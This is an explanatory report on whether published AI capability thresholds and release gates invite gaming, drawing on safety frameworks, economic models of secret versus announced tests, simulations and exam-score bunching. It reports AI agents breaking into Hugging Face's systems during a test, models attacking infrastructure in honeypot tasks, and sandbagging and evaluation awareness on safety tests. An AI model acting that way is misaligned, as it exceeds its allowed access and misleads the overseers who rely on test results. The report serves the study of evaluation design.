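# Whether public thresholds for AI capability and release invite gaming

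## What is made public, and what counts as gaming

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. A typical rule names an ability, such as giving a novice real help with making a known biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards or a delay once a model has that ability. Legislators have also set thresholds, mostly in quantities that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check whether a developer complied with it. It also tells developers, their rivals and would-be attackers where the threshold is, so they can try to land on whichever side suits them without becoming any safer.

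A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and ties safeguards to them, though companies use different names for these documents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Publication is no longer wholly voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to post a framework on their websites and to describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

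### Thresholds, gates and triggers

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

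A release gate forbids deploying a model, or developing it further, until it meets stated conditions. OpenAI attaches one to each level. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

A model can cross a capability threshold and still pass the gate for release. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. The Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, uses a separate line to decide whether a model with its safeguards is acceptable to deploy or train further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first model the company had put at that level, and judged its safeguards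 good enough for release. OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A gate does not have to include a test. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

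A legal trigger is a measurable quantity in a law that brings a developer or a model under a duty. The best-known is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and puts extra duties on the developer, once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation). Export controls also set legal triggers for hardware. A rule that the United States issued in October 2022 required a company to have a licence to sell China a chip that reached both a set processing speed and a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

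These thresholds differ in how closely the quantity they measure is tied to harm. Compute is easy to count, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less of it, and recommends using compute at most as a first filter. Capability is more closely tied to harm. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, is the most direct, but AI developers do not yet have reliable methods for estimating that risk.

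### The line, the test and the date

The threshold in an AI rule, the test that measures how far a model is from it, and the date of the test can each be public or secret. An exam board, for example, can publish the pass mark and the exam date but keep the questions secret. Arguments about "public thresholds" often switch between these three things.

When OpenAI evaluated Astra, it changed one of the tests but not the Critical threshold, whose wording had been public since April 2025. The test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build working attacks from known vulnerabilities, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

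A confidential test, in the strict sense, is one whose questions, tasks or scoring the tester withholds from the party under test. OpenAI's internal benchmark does not qualify, because OpenAI wrote it, ran it and trained the model it tested. OpenAI also knows when its automated tests will happen, because it runs them on every covered model before deployment. The date can be kept secret from a company only when someone else does the testing, as in an unannounced inspection, where the inspected party cannot predict the date or the target.

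Thresholds also differ in how much judgement it takes to decide that a model has crossed them. Deciding whether a training run used more than 10^25 operations takes little, and the disputes are about how to count them. OpenAI relies more on judgement. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a given level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can ask for deeper study or, if the scores fall short of the indicative thresholds, conclude that no further action is necessary. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

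A company using its judgement can respond earlier than a rigid rule would require. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level 25 days after tightening the controls. But nothing in the arrangement guarantees that discretion will always lead to an earlier response.

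A numerical threshold can still leave room for judgment. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported on a confidential Anthropic draft for Congress, which Politico had obtained. Under the draft, the law would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Applying those figures requires estimating the damage an unreleased model might do, and two honest estimators could disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

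### What gaming is

Gaming means changing the measured result, or the category one falls into, without the change in risk that the rule's makers wanted. Suppose two developers' models each score just under a threshold for help with biological weapons. One developer filtered the dangerous material out of its training data, so its model can't provide the answers. The other trained its model to answer incorrectly when questions are phrased like those in the test, but the model still provides the dangerous information when they are phrased differently. The developer that filtered its data has complied, even if it did so only to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold, because it reduced the risk as the rule's makers wanted.

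The definition of gaming depends on risk, which nobody measures directly, so observers usually have to infer whether gaming has occurred. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. If it stopped training early and ended up with a weaker model, the rule has more or less worked. If it found a better training recipe and built the same dangerous model with less compute, the rule has failed to cover it. Calling that gaming is a stretch if the developer would have adopted the more efficient recipe anyway, though the effect on the rule is the same.

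In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The simplest way to game a threshold is to stay nominally below it. A developer can stop a training run just short of a compute limit, or get the remaining improvement from techniques that the compute count misses. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning, where a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, can produce new capabilities with less training than before.

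A developer can also prepare the model for the known test, as in the example of the model that underperforms on cue, or test it badly. A model with weak tools, or one that still refuses dangerous questions, will score low even if a determined attacker could get much more out of it. To address this, OpenAI commits in its framework to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats any single result as a lower bound.

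The choice of measure can also invite gaming. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the industry base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The report added that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from the company's internal code. A threshold based on perplexity alone would let a developer make gains that the measure misses, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. None of this suggests that OpenAI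 chose perplexity to flatter itself.

Whether OpenAI's framework covers a release can also depend on whether the release counts as a new model or an update. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) only if their capabilities rise more than expected. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

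Finally, a company that sets its own threshold can change it. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. The Frontier Model Forum warns that baselines which shift with the market can produce "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each below the threshold, add up to a large one.

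Developers also rewrite whole frameworks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing this in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical level. Revision by itself is not gaming, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. A revision counts as gaming if it allows a risk that the old threshold would have stopped.

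### Who games, and in which direction

A developer whose release depends on test results wants a low score on tests of dangerous capability and a high score on tests of safeguards. One safeguard test is OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts that try to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

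The same flaw in a test therefore does opposite damage in the two cases. If Astra had seen the ExploitBench answers in training, its perfect score overstated its ability, and the error fell on the cautious side. Had a set of jailbreak prompts leaked into training, the refusal rate would have gone up and the safeguards would have looked stronger than they were. (Commerce complicates this, since a developer that wants a low capability score for its gate may want a high one for its customers.)

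Developers have the most opportunity to game a threshold, because they mostly write, run and grade the tests themselves. Where a framework adjusts to the rest of the market, a rival's careless release gives other developers grounds to relax their own standards. A hostile state that knows an export limit can buy the best chip below it. Malicious users can study a published safeguard test for what it leaves out, and OpenAI allows itself to redact its disclosures where safety requires it.

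The tested model may itself game the test. OpenAI tracks what it calls sandbagging, a model's ability and propensity to perform differently on safety or capability tests than under real conditions. Sandbagging on purpose depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tasks that tempt a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is less reassuring if it recognised the trap.

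### Three positions

Some argue that fixed public thresholds are necessary for accountability. The Frontier Model Forum argues that when developers set thresholds before building a model, everyone can prepare for a hazard in advance, and that without them safety decisions become ad hoc. Others who favor fixed thresholds think the existing ones are not fixed enough. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects their complaints, including that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means. He cites the British government's advice that thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. He proposes a standard list of precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model must have before it can have the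 dangerous one. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar complaint about the framework's safeguards sections, saying that they give no level of assurance and so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

Advocates of unpredictable tests can accept a public threshold, but they don't want developers to know the test's contents or timing in advance. They argue that a score is meaningful only if the developer could not train on the questions or prepare for the inspection. They therefore want testers to keep the tasks and scoring secret, replace them before they leak, and inspect without notice. The UK AI Security Institute keeps details of its methods confidential for this reason, and OpenAI had a narrower version of the same concern about ExploitBench. Amodei's call for embedded assessment has a related aim, which is to give independent evaluators employee-like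 access inside a developer so that they can verify safety claims themselves.

The remaining position is that overall judgement should replace rigid thresholds. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage. OpenAI grants that even shared industry standards will need some judgement to interpret. On this view, a score is one piece of evidence about whether all the protections together are enough for a particular model, level of access and setting. The usual way to make that assessment is a safety case, which Pistillo describes as a structured, evidence-based rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting. When he wrote, no frontier company had published one. By November 2026, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new internal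 processes.

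## Theory and simulation: when announcing a test helps and when it backfires

An evaluator with a limited budget can check an AI model for only some possible problems, and must decide how much to tell the developer about the checks beforehand. Economists have studied the same problem in policing, exams and bank supervision. In their models, announcing the checks sometimes works better than keeping them secret. Secrecy can lead people to follow every rule because any of them might be checked, but when enforcement is weak, it can also make the risk of breaking each rule too small to deter anyone.

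### Ten risk areas and three tests

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, examined the concern that high-stakes exams lead teachers to cover only the material on the exam. He compared the problem to catching speeding drivers. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the chance of a ticket is too small to matter.

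Suppose an AI developer's model has ten risk areas, and fixing each one costs the developer $1 million. An outside evaluator has time to test three. The developer loses $F million for each area that fails a test because it was left unfixed.

If the evaluator names the three areas in advance, the developer fixes those three whenever F is greater than 1. It ignores the other seven, which carry no penalty. If the evaluator draws the three in secret, each area has a 3 in 10 chance of being tested, so the average penalty for leaving it unfixed is 0.3F. The developer fixes all ten if 0.3F is greater than 1, which means F is above about 3.33, and otherwise fixes none.

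With F = 5, the developer fixes ten areas if the tests are secret and three if the evaluator announces them. With F = 3, it still fixes three if the evaluator announces the tests, but it fixes none if they are secret, because fixing everything would cost 10 and failing all three tests would cost only 9.

By the same logic, Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard do better when they know exactly what the exam requires, while abler students do better with a vaguer standard.

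When F is 3, the evaluator does better by publishing a shortlist of eight areas and hiding which three it will test than by full announcement or full secrecy. Each area then has a 3 in 8 chance of being tested, so the average penalty for leaving it unfixed is 1.125, and the developer fixes all eight. The table shows how many areas the developer fixes at different penalties, using the longest shortlist on which it still fixes every area.

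| Penalty F | Evaluator names its three tests | Secret draw from all ten | Secret draw from a published shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 3 (shortlist of 3) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 (shortlist of 5) |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 (shortlist of 8) |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 (all ten listed) |

Announcing the full test is best only when the penalty barely exceeds the cost of a fix. Otherwise, the evaluator does better by announcing which topics the test covers but keeping the questions secret.

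These numbers assume, among other things, that every area costs the same to fix, so under a secret draw the developer fixes either all of them or none. Suppose that five areas cost 0.5 each and five cost 2 each, with F = 3. A secret draw from all ten leads the developer to fix only the five cheap ones. If the evaluator instead announced tests of two expensive areas and drew the third test in secret from the five cheap ones, the developer would fix all seven. This resembles Lazear's general rule that incentives need to be concentrated on those who find it costly to act.

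The example also treats all ten areas as equally dangerous. If three of them carried most of the risk, the evaluator would lose little by announcing those three.

A more serious assumption is that the developer responds to a known test by making a real fix. If knowing the questions lets it fake a fix for 0.2, say by training the model to refuse those exact prompts, it will fake all three and the announcement will achieve nothing. So the case for announcing tests depends on whether the developer could pass them without reducing the risk. A fixed list of prompts is much easier to fake than a speed check, since a driver who passes the radar slowly really is driving slowly there.

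The penalty also matters. At a release gate, one failed test may block the whole release, rather than each failure bringing a separate fine. If the developer loses D when a release is blocked, it fixes three announced areas when D is above 3, but fixes all ten under a secret draw only when D is above 10. Secret tests therefore suit gates with serious consequences. Under a voluntary framework, where a company can release its model anyway, D is small, and a secret test may lead the company to fix fewer areas than a published one would.

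### Concentrating the checks

The shortlist works because it concentrates the threat until it is just strong enough to change the developer's decision. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) derived a general version of this result for policing in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. They use "crackdown" to mean a publicised burst of checks on an arbitrary group that is no more prone to crime than anyone else.

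In their example, a town has 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and half would commit one unless they were certain that the police would catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check, which deters nobody, and 50 people commit crimes. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, eye colour is unrelated to crime, and the police announce that they will check all the brown-eyed people and only them. Then only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes offend, so the same number of checks halves the crime rate.

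In the general model, a person gains x from an offence, the police check that person with probability p, and an offender who is checked pays a penalty T. The person offends if x is greater than pT. The best way to allocate checks depends on how the share of offenders falls as p rises. If each extra bit of policing deters fewer people than the last, the police should spread their checks evenly, and crackdowns increase offending. If light policing deters almost nobody and heavy policing deters many, the police should concentrate their checks. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need more than two levels of intensity, and that the groups policed at each level can differ in size.

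This result requires publicity, because people who don't know they face heavier checks won't change their behaviour. The publicity can be partial, as it is under the shortlist policy. For example, police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced that they would monitor a section of highway, roughly 30 to 40 kilometres long, within a six-hour window. They did not announce which direction of traffic they would monitor or exactly where the radar would be, and they generally hid it so that drivers could not slow down beside it and then speed up again. Eeckhout and colleagues used records from 2000 to 2003, covering 6.5 million cars, to estimate how much the announced checks deterred speeding. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

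The policing model may not carry over to AI, because it requires that offenders cannot easily move from the heavily checked group to the other group. People in the example can't change their eye colour, but an AI developer can often make the equivalent move. If evaluators announced a year of close attention to biological risks, a company could hold back its riskiest biology model until the following year.

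The police also want to minimise the number of offences, so they can accept leaving the blue-eyed group alone if total crime falls. Someone worried about a single catastrophic release would not accept a published list of areas that no one will test, even if developers fixed more areas overall.

### Hiding the weights

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, found another reason for secrecy, which depends on people's dislike of risk. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would test.

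In one model, an agent works on two tasks and knows which one it finds easier. The principal, who pays for the work, doesn't know which task that is and wants a reasonable amount of effort on both. If the principal publishes how much each task counts, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one.

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between protecting its model from theft and training it to refuse dangerous requests. A published scheme gives one point per unit for either task, and the developer finds refusal training slightly easier, so it puts all ten units there. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task earns two points per unit and which earns none, and the developer has to do the work before it learns the result. Putting all ten units into refusal training would earn either 20 points or none, while putting five into each task would earn 10 either way. Both plans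 average 10 points, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort, provided protecting the model isn't too much harder than refusal training.

Ederer and colleagues compared only schemes in which the final payment rises linearly with measured performance. Among these, no published scheme could get both types of agent (those who prefer one task and those who prefer the other) to work on both tasks, even when agents could choose from a menu of schemes. Randomising between two schemes could achieve this. The more unequal the weights in the two possible schemes, the more evenly the agent divided its effort.

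Opacity exposes the agent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk wants higher pay for bearing it, so a published scheme that induces the same total effort is cheaper. Opacity is worth this cost only if the agent knows something about its own preferences that the principal doesn't, dislikes risk enough to hedge, and does work that is valuable mainly when balanced across tasks. Otherwise, some published scheme does better. Ederer and colleagues also identified cases where opacity beats every published scheme of this kind, including when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, and when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the principal can measure performance accurately.

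AI developers fit some of these conditions better than others. They know much more than evaluators about where their safety work is weak, and that work often needs balance, since even excellent refusal training does little good if someone can steal the model and remove the training. It is less clear whether companies dislike risk enough. A start-up raising money on its next release may hedge against an unpredictable test, while a large company with many products may treat a failure as an ordinary business loss and keep doing the easier work.

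Lazear's example does not depend on attitudes to risk in this way. The evaluator always runs exactly three tests, so a developer is certain to lose 3F if it fixes nothing and to pay 10 if it fixes everything.

### A public pass mark and a secret model

Bank stress tests are closer to AI safety testing than speed checks are, because in both, the party being tested understands the risk better than the tester does. In a stress test, a regulator uses a statistical model to estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe shock. For years the Federal Reserve gave banks only a broad description of its models, partly because it feared banks would game them.

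Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, asked whether a regulator should reveal its model before the test. In their set-up, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate of that value, which represents its model's output. The bank wants to buy the risky asset whatever its true value, but society gains only if that value is high enough. A bank always passes if it buys the safe asset, but if it buys the risky one, it passes only when the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. A bank that fails must give up the risky asset and bear a cost c.

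The bank knows the pass mark in every version of the model. Only the regulator's estimate is secret.

If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows the asset would do badly in a crisis. It ignores its own knowledge because only the regulator's estimate affects whether it passes.

If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its chance of passing, and it knows that a worse asset is more likely to fail. It buys if p × u is at least (1 − p) × c, where p is its chance of passing, u is its gain from the asset and c is its loss from failing. If u is 1, a bank that loses 4 by failing buys only if its chance of passing is at least 80%, while a bank that loses 0.25 buys if its chance is at least 20%. Secrecy therefore helps the regulator because the bank uses its private knowledge to avoid worse assets, but it can also make the bank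 so cautious that it turns down assets that would benefit everyone.

Leitner and Williams proved that complete secrecy about the model beats complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. When secrecy makes the bank too cautious, the regulator can lower the pass mark until the bank makes the good investments again. If the regulator can't move the pass mark, revealing the model is better whenever secrecy would do more harm by making the bank too cautious than good by preventing gaming.

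Revealing the test is also better when banks differ widely and the regulator must hold them all to one pass mark. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists, explains that no single mark suits all of them. Lowering the mark to encourage banks that dread failing also encourages banks that hardly mind it, and these take too much risk.

AI rules may well be in this position. A shared industry threshold, like the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would set one pass mark for companies with very different amounts to lose by failing. A small developer with one product might delay a harmless model for months because it feared a test it could not predict, while a richer rival accepted the risk of failing. This is the best argument for disclosure from these models, because it holds even though disclosure leads to gaming.

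The regulator can also reveal part of the model. It might promise to tell the bank whenever its estimate for an asset is very high, and otherwise stay silent. The bank then treats silence as a warning and becomes more careful. But when the regulator reports a very high estimate, the bank buys the asset even if its own information is unfavourable. In the published version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. For frontier AI, the first condition seems to favour some disclosure, because competition gives developers a strong appetite for risk, but the second seems to favour secrecy, because the harms that the thresholds are meant to prevent are extremely severe.

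Even publishing worked examples can distort behaviour. An extension of the model suggests that if a regulator shows how its own model treats some hypothetical loan portfolios, too many banks will copy those portfolios, because they know how the regulator will score them. An AI evaluator that publishes sample tasks could likewise concentrate developers' safety work on those tasks.

Secrecy in this model also requires the regulator to stick to its policy. Under the best secret policy, the regulator sometimes fails a bank whose investment it believes is worthwhile, because the threat of failing the test keeps banks careful. An AI evaluator would likewise have to be willing to block a release that its evidence suggested was probably fine, and it might not stay willing with a company and its customers waiting.

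### Vague lines

In all of these models, those being tested know what is required of them. The speed limit is public, the bank knows its pass mark, and Ederer's agent knows which two payment schemes are possible. Lawyers separately debate whether the line should be precise at all.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the usual economic account of legal rules and standards in 1992. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is set before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides what was excessive. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to investigate in advance. Standards take more work to use because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and courts have to decide case by case. Kaplow concluded that rules are better for conduct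 that happens often, since lawmakers write them only once, and that standards are better for conduct that is rare and varied.

Frontier AI releases are few, and each new model may raise problems that its predecessors did not. By Kaplow's reasoning, this favours standards over rules, at least until regulators have seen enough cases to write good rules. But a standard relies on someone deciding after the fact, which does little to prevent irreversible harm. A release gate avoids part of this problem because an official can apply a vague standard before release, but the developer still has to guess how the official will decide while building the model.

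Kaplow's argument is mainly about the cost of information. Ederer and colleagues cite others for the argument about gaming. Weisbach argued in 2000 that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules, and Scott and Triantis argued in 2006 that vague contract terms can encourage the parties to respect the contract's spirit. A company that doesn't know where a line is can't stop just short of it. It may stay well clear, or it may go further than a precise rule would have allowed if it expects to win a later dispute.

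Kaplow also separated precision from simplicity. A precise rule can be detailed, with different speed limits for different roads and weather. Some objections to bright lines, such as that a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently, come from using one crude measure. A more detailed rule could fix this without becoming vague.

### Two simulations from 2026

Theoretical models of this kind usually have one regulator and one firm that knows its best response. Two papers from 2026 used simulations to study firms that learn from experience or report repeatedly. Neither simulation is fitted to data from real firms, so the results depend on the assumptions and don't measure how much gaming occurs.

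*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms over 240 periods. In each period, a firm chose one of seven strategies, from exceeding the legal requirements to openly breaking the law. Firms learned by trial and error which strategies were profitable, and they could copy successful competitors. The legal limit started at 0.58 on a scale of risk, and the main measure was the share of firms whose actual conduct was legal but within 0.045 of the limit. The simulation ran 30 times for each regulatory regime.

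Clear, machine-readable rules increased the clustering of firms near the line, but more than a third were already there under vague rules. With clear rules, the share near the line rose from 0.367 to 0.411, and an index of harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202.

Clearer rules also make clustering easier to see, even if firms have not changed their behaviour. The simulation therefore tracked actual conduct separately from the regulator's measurement of it. The share near the line rose much more in the regulator's measurements, from 0.281 to 0.403, than in actual conduct, so looking only at measured scores would have greatly overstated the change in behaviour.

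The clear-rules condition also combined several changes. Firms adjusted faster and copied one another more readily, and the regulator's measurements were more precise. In a separate set of 12 runs, more precise measurements alone produced a share of 0.376, compared with 0.413 for all the changes together. Most of the effect therefore comes from assumptions about how firms learn from clear rules, which are plausible but which the simulation cannot test.

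The paper then tested several ways to counter the clustering. A regulator that periodically moved the limit and changed its audit rate reduced the harm index slightly, to 0.194, but had almost no effect on the share of firms near the limit, because firms resettled near the new one. An anti-gaming design combined partly random audits with an outcome check, which triggered a review when a noisy and sometimes delayed signal suggested that a firm was causing harm. Compared with the fixed clear rules, this design reduced the share of firms near the limit by 0.032 and the harm index by 0.025, while using no more audits on average.

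He also removed the parts of this design one at a time, in 12 runs each:

| Design | Share near the line | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming design | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| Without random audits | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| Extra audits only | 0.408 | 0.196 |

The outcome check accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harm, and randomisation added little. Increasing the chance of an audit by a third without using either measure barely helped.

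This is awkward for AI policy because an outcome check can only use outcomes that have already occurred. It suits harms that appear often and early, such as bad advice to consumers. For a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, the check might provide no information until the catastrophe had happened, and until then the regulator would have to rely on the weaker part of the design. Near misses and smaller incidents might serve as a substitute, but the simulation does not cover them.

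The anti-gaming design also did not make clear rules better than vague ones on these two measures. In the main runs, it lowered harm to 0.177, about the same as the 0.175 under vague rules, but the share near the line was still slightly higher than under vague rules. Any advantage over vague rules would have to come from benefits of clarity that these measures leave out, such as helping honest firms comply.

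Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied audit timing in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. Their simulated company reports a score in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks the true value in some of them. In one test, the auditor picked four rounds at random. The company reported honestly in the audited rounds and overstated its score by 0.05 in the others.

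When the auditor chose four rounds at random but published them in advance, it never caught the company, which misreported in all eight of the other rounds. The company could no longer follow this strategy when the auditor published only the method of choosing and kept the draw private. Burnat and Davidson then tried two other strategies, in which the company either overstated its score in every round or guessed the audit dates and was honest only on those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds.

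Randomness alone therefore gives no protection. An inspection agency could choose next year's visits at random and still lose the whole benefit by publishing the schedule.

The benchmark measures detection but not deterrence, because the simulated company has no profits or penalties and carries on after the auditor catches it. The company that overstated in every round did as much unaudited misreporting under the private schedule as the schedule-aware company did under the public one. A private draw would reduce misreporting only if detection led to a penalty large enough to matter, as in Lazear's example.

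Burnat and Davidson also found a way to pass the audits without knowing their dates. The auditor allowed for random error, so it accepted larger gaps for smaller samples. For a score of 0.5, it would flag a gap above about 0.031 with 1,000 cases, but only above about 0.098 with 100. A company that cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 could therefore overstate its score by 0.05 and pass every audit. Requiring a minimum sample size caught this at the first check, though it would also flag a company that honestly had few cases. AI evaluations have the same weakness when a developer runs a dangerous-capability test only a few times and treats the uncertain result as a pass.

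## Records from other fields: what happens around a published line, test or timetable

Economists have looked for gaming in exam marks, company payrolls, car ratings and air-pollution readings. The rules behind these records had real stakes, unlike the simulations by He and by Burnat and Davidson. But people who game a rule rarely admit it in writing, so researchers usually have to infer gaming from patterns in the numbers, which can also have innocent causes.

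### How to measure bunching

Bunching is an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a line. Economists first measured it in tax records, where incomes cluster around the points at which tax rates change. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews later uses of this method of measurement in education, social insurance and regulation. The method relies on the assumption that, in a large population, a graph of how many people have each level of ability, income or size should be smooth.

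Suppose 4,000 pupils sit an exam with a pass mark of 65. The researcher first decides how far below the mark a score could be and still get pushed over it, say five points. She leaves out the scores from 60 to 65 and fits a smooth curve to the counts at all the other scores. The curve then gives an estimate of how many pupils would have got each score from 60 to 65 if there had been no pass mark. Here are some invented results:

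| Score | Expected without the pass mark | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 94 | 95 | +1 |
| 60 | 96 | 60 | −36 |
| 61 | 98 | 59 | −39 |
| 62 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 63 | 102 | 60 | −42 |
| 64 | 104 | 61 | −43 |
| 65 (pass) | 106 | 310 | +204 |
| 66 | 108 | 106 | −2 |

There are 200 pupils missing below the mark and 204 too many at it. Both numbers estimate how many pupils moved, each with a little error, so the researcher averages them:

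pupils moved = ½ × (shortfall from 60 to 64 + excess at 65) = ½ × (200 + 204) = 202

That is about 5% of everyone who sat the exam, but about 40% of the 500 who would otherwise have just failed.

Results can pile up at one point without any cheating. Pupils who fail may resit until they pass, which produces a spike at the pass mark. Pupils who study just hard enough to pass also produce one, and they have learned the material. A spike can come from the scoring scale too. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) describe a New York science exam on which 1,820 students scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78. Two raw marks converted to a 77, while only one converted to each of its neighbours.

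The standard method of estimating bunching can also mislead when this year's value depends heavily on last year's, as a firm's workforce does, or when some cases drop out of the data instead of moving across the line. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that the method detected bunching too often in simulations based on household incomes and overestimated bunching among charities.

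The method can also miss manipulation. If teachers added five points to every script, the curve would stay smooth and the method would find nothing, because it measures only the extra manipulation near the line.

### New York's pass mark

The Regents exams are New York State's high-school exit exams. To graduate, students had to reach a published score, originally 55 and later 65, in each of five core subjects. For most of the 2000s, teachers at the students' own schools marked the exams, including the essays.

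Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that teachers had pushed about 6% of all the exams over a pass mark, including 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The practice was widespread, since no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero.

Students could hardly have produced this pattern themselves. Each exam had its own chart for converting raw marks into final scores, and only the markers saw it, so a student could not aim for exactly 65. The distribution of the excess scores also points to the markers. In maths and science, where a marker could add a single point, nearly all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more mark on an essay typically raised the final score by four points, for example from 63 to 67, and the excess was spread over the few scores above the line.

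The pattern does not look like schools correcting mistakes, although state rules did require a second marking of maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. Honest corrections would have lowered some scores as well as raising others, and would not have stopped as soon as a student reached 65.

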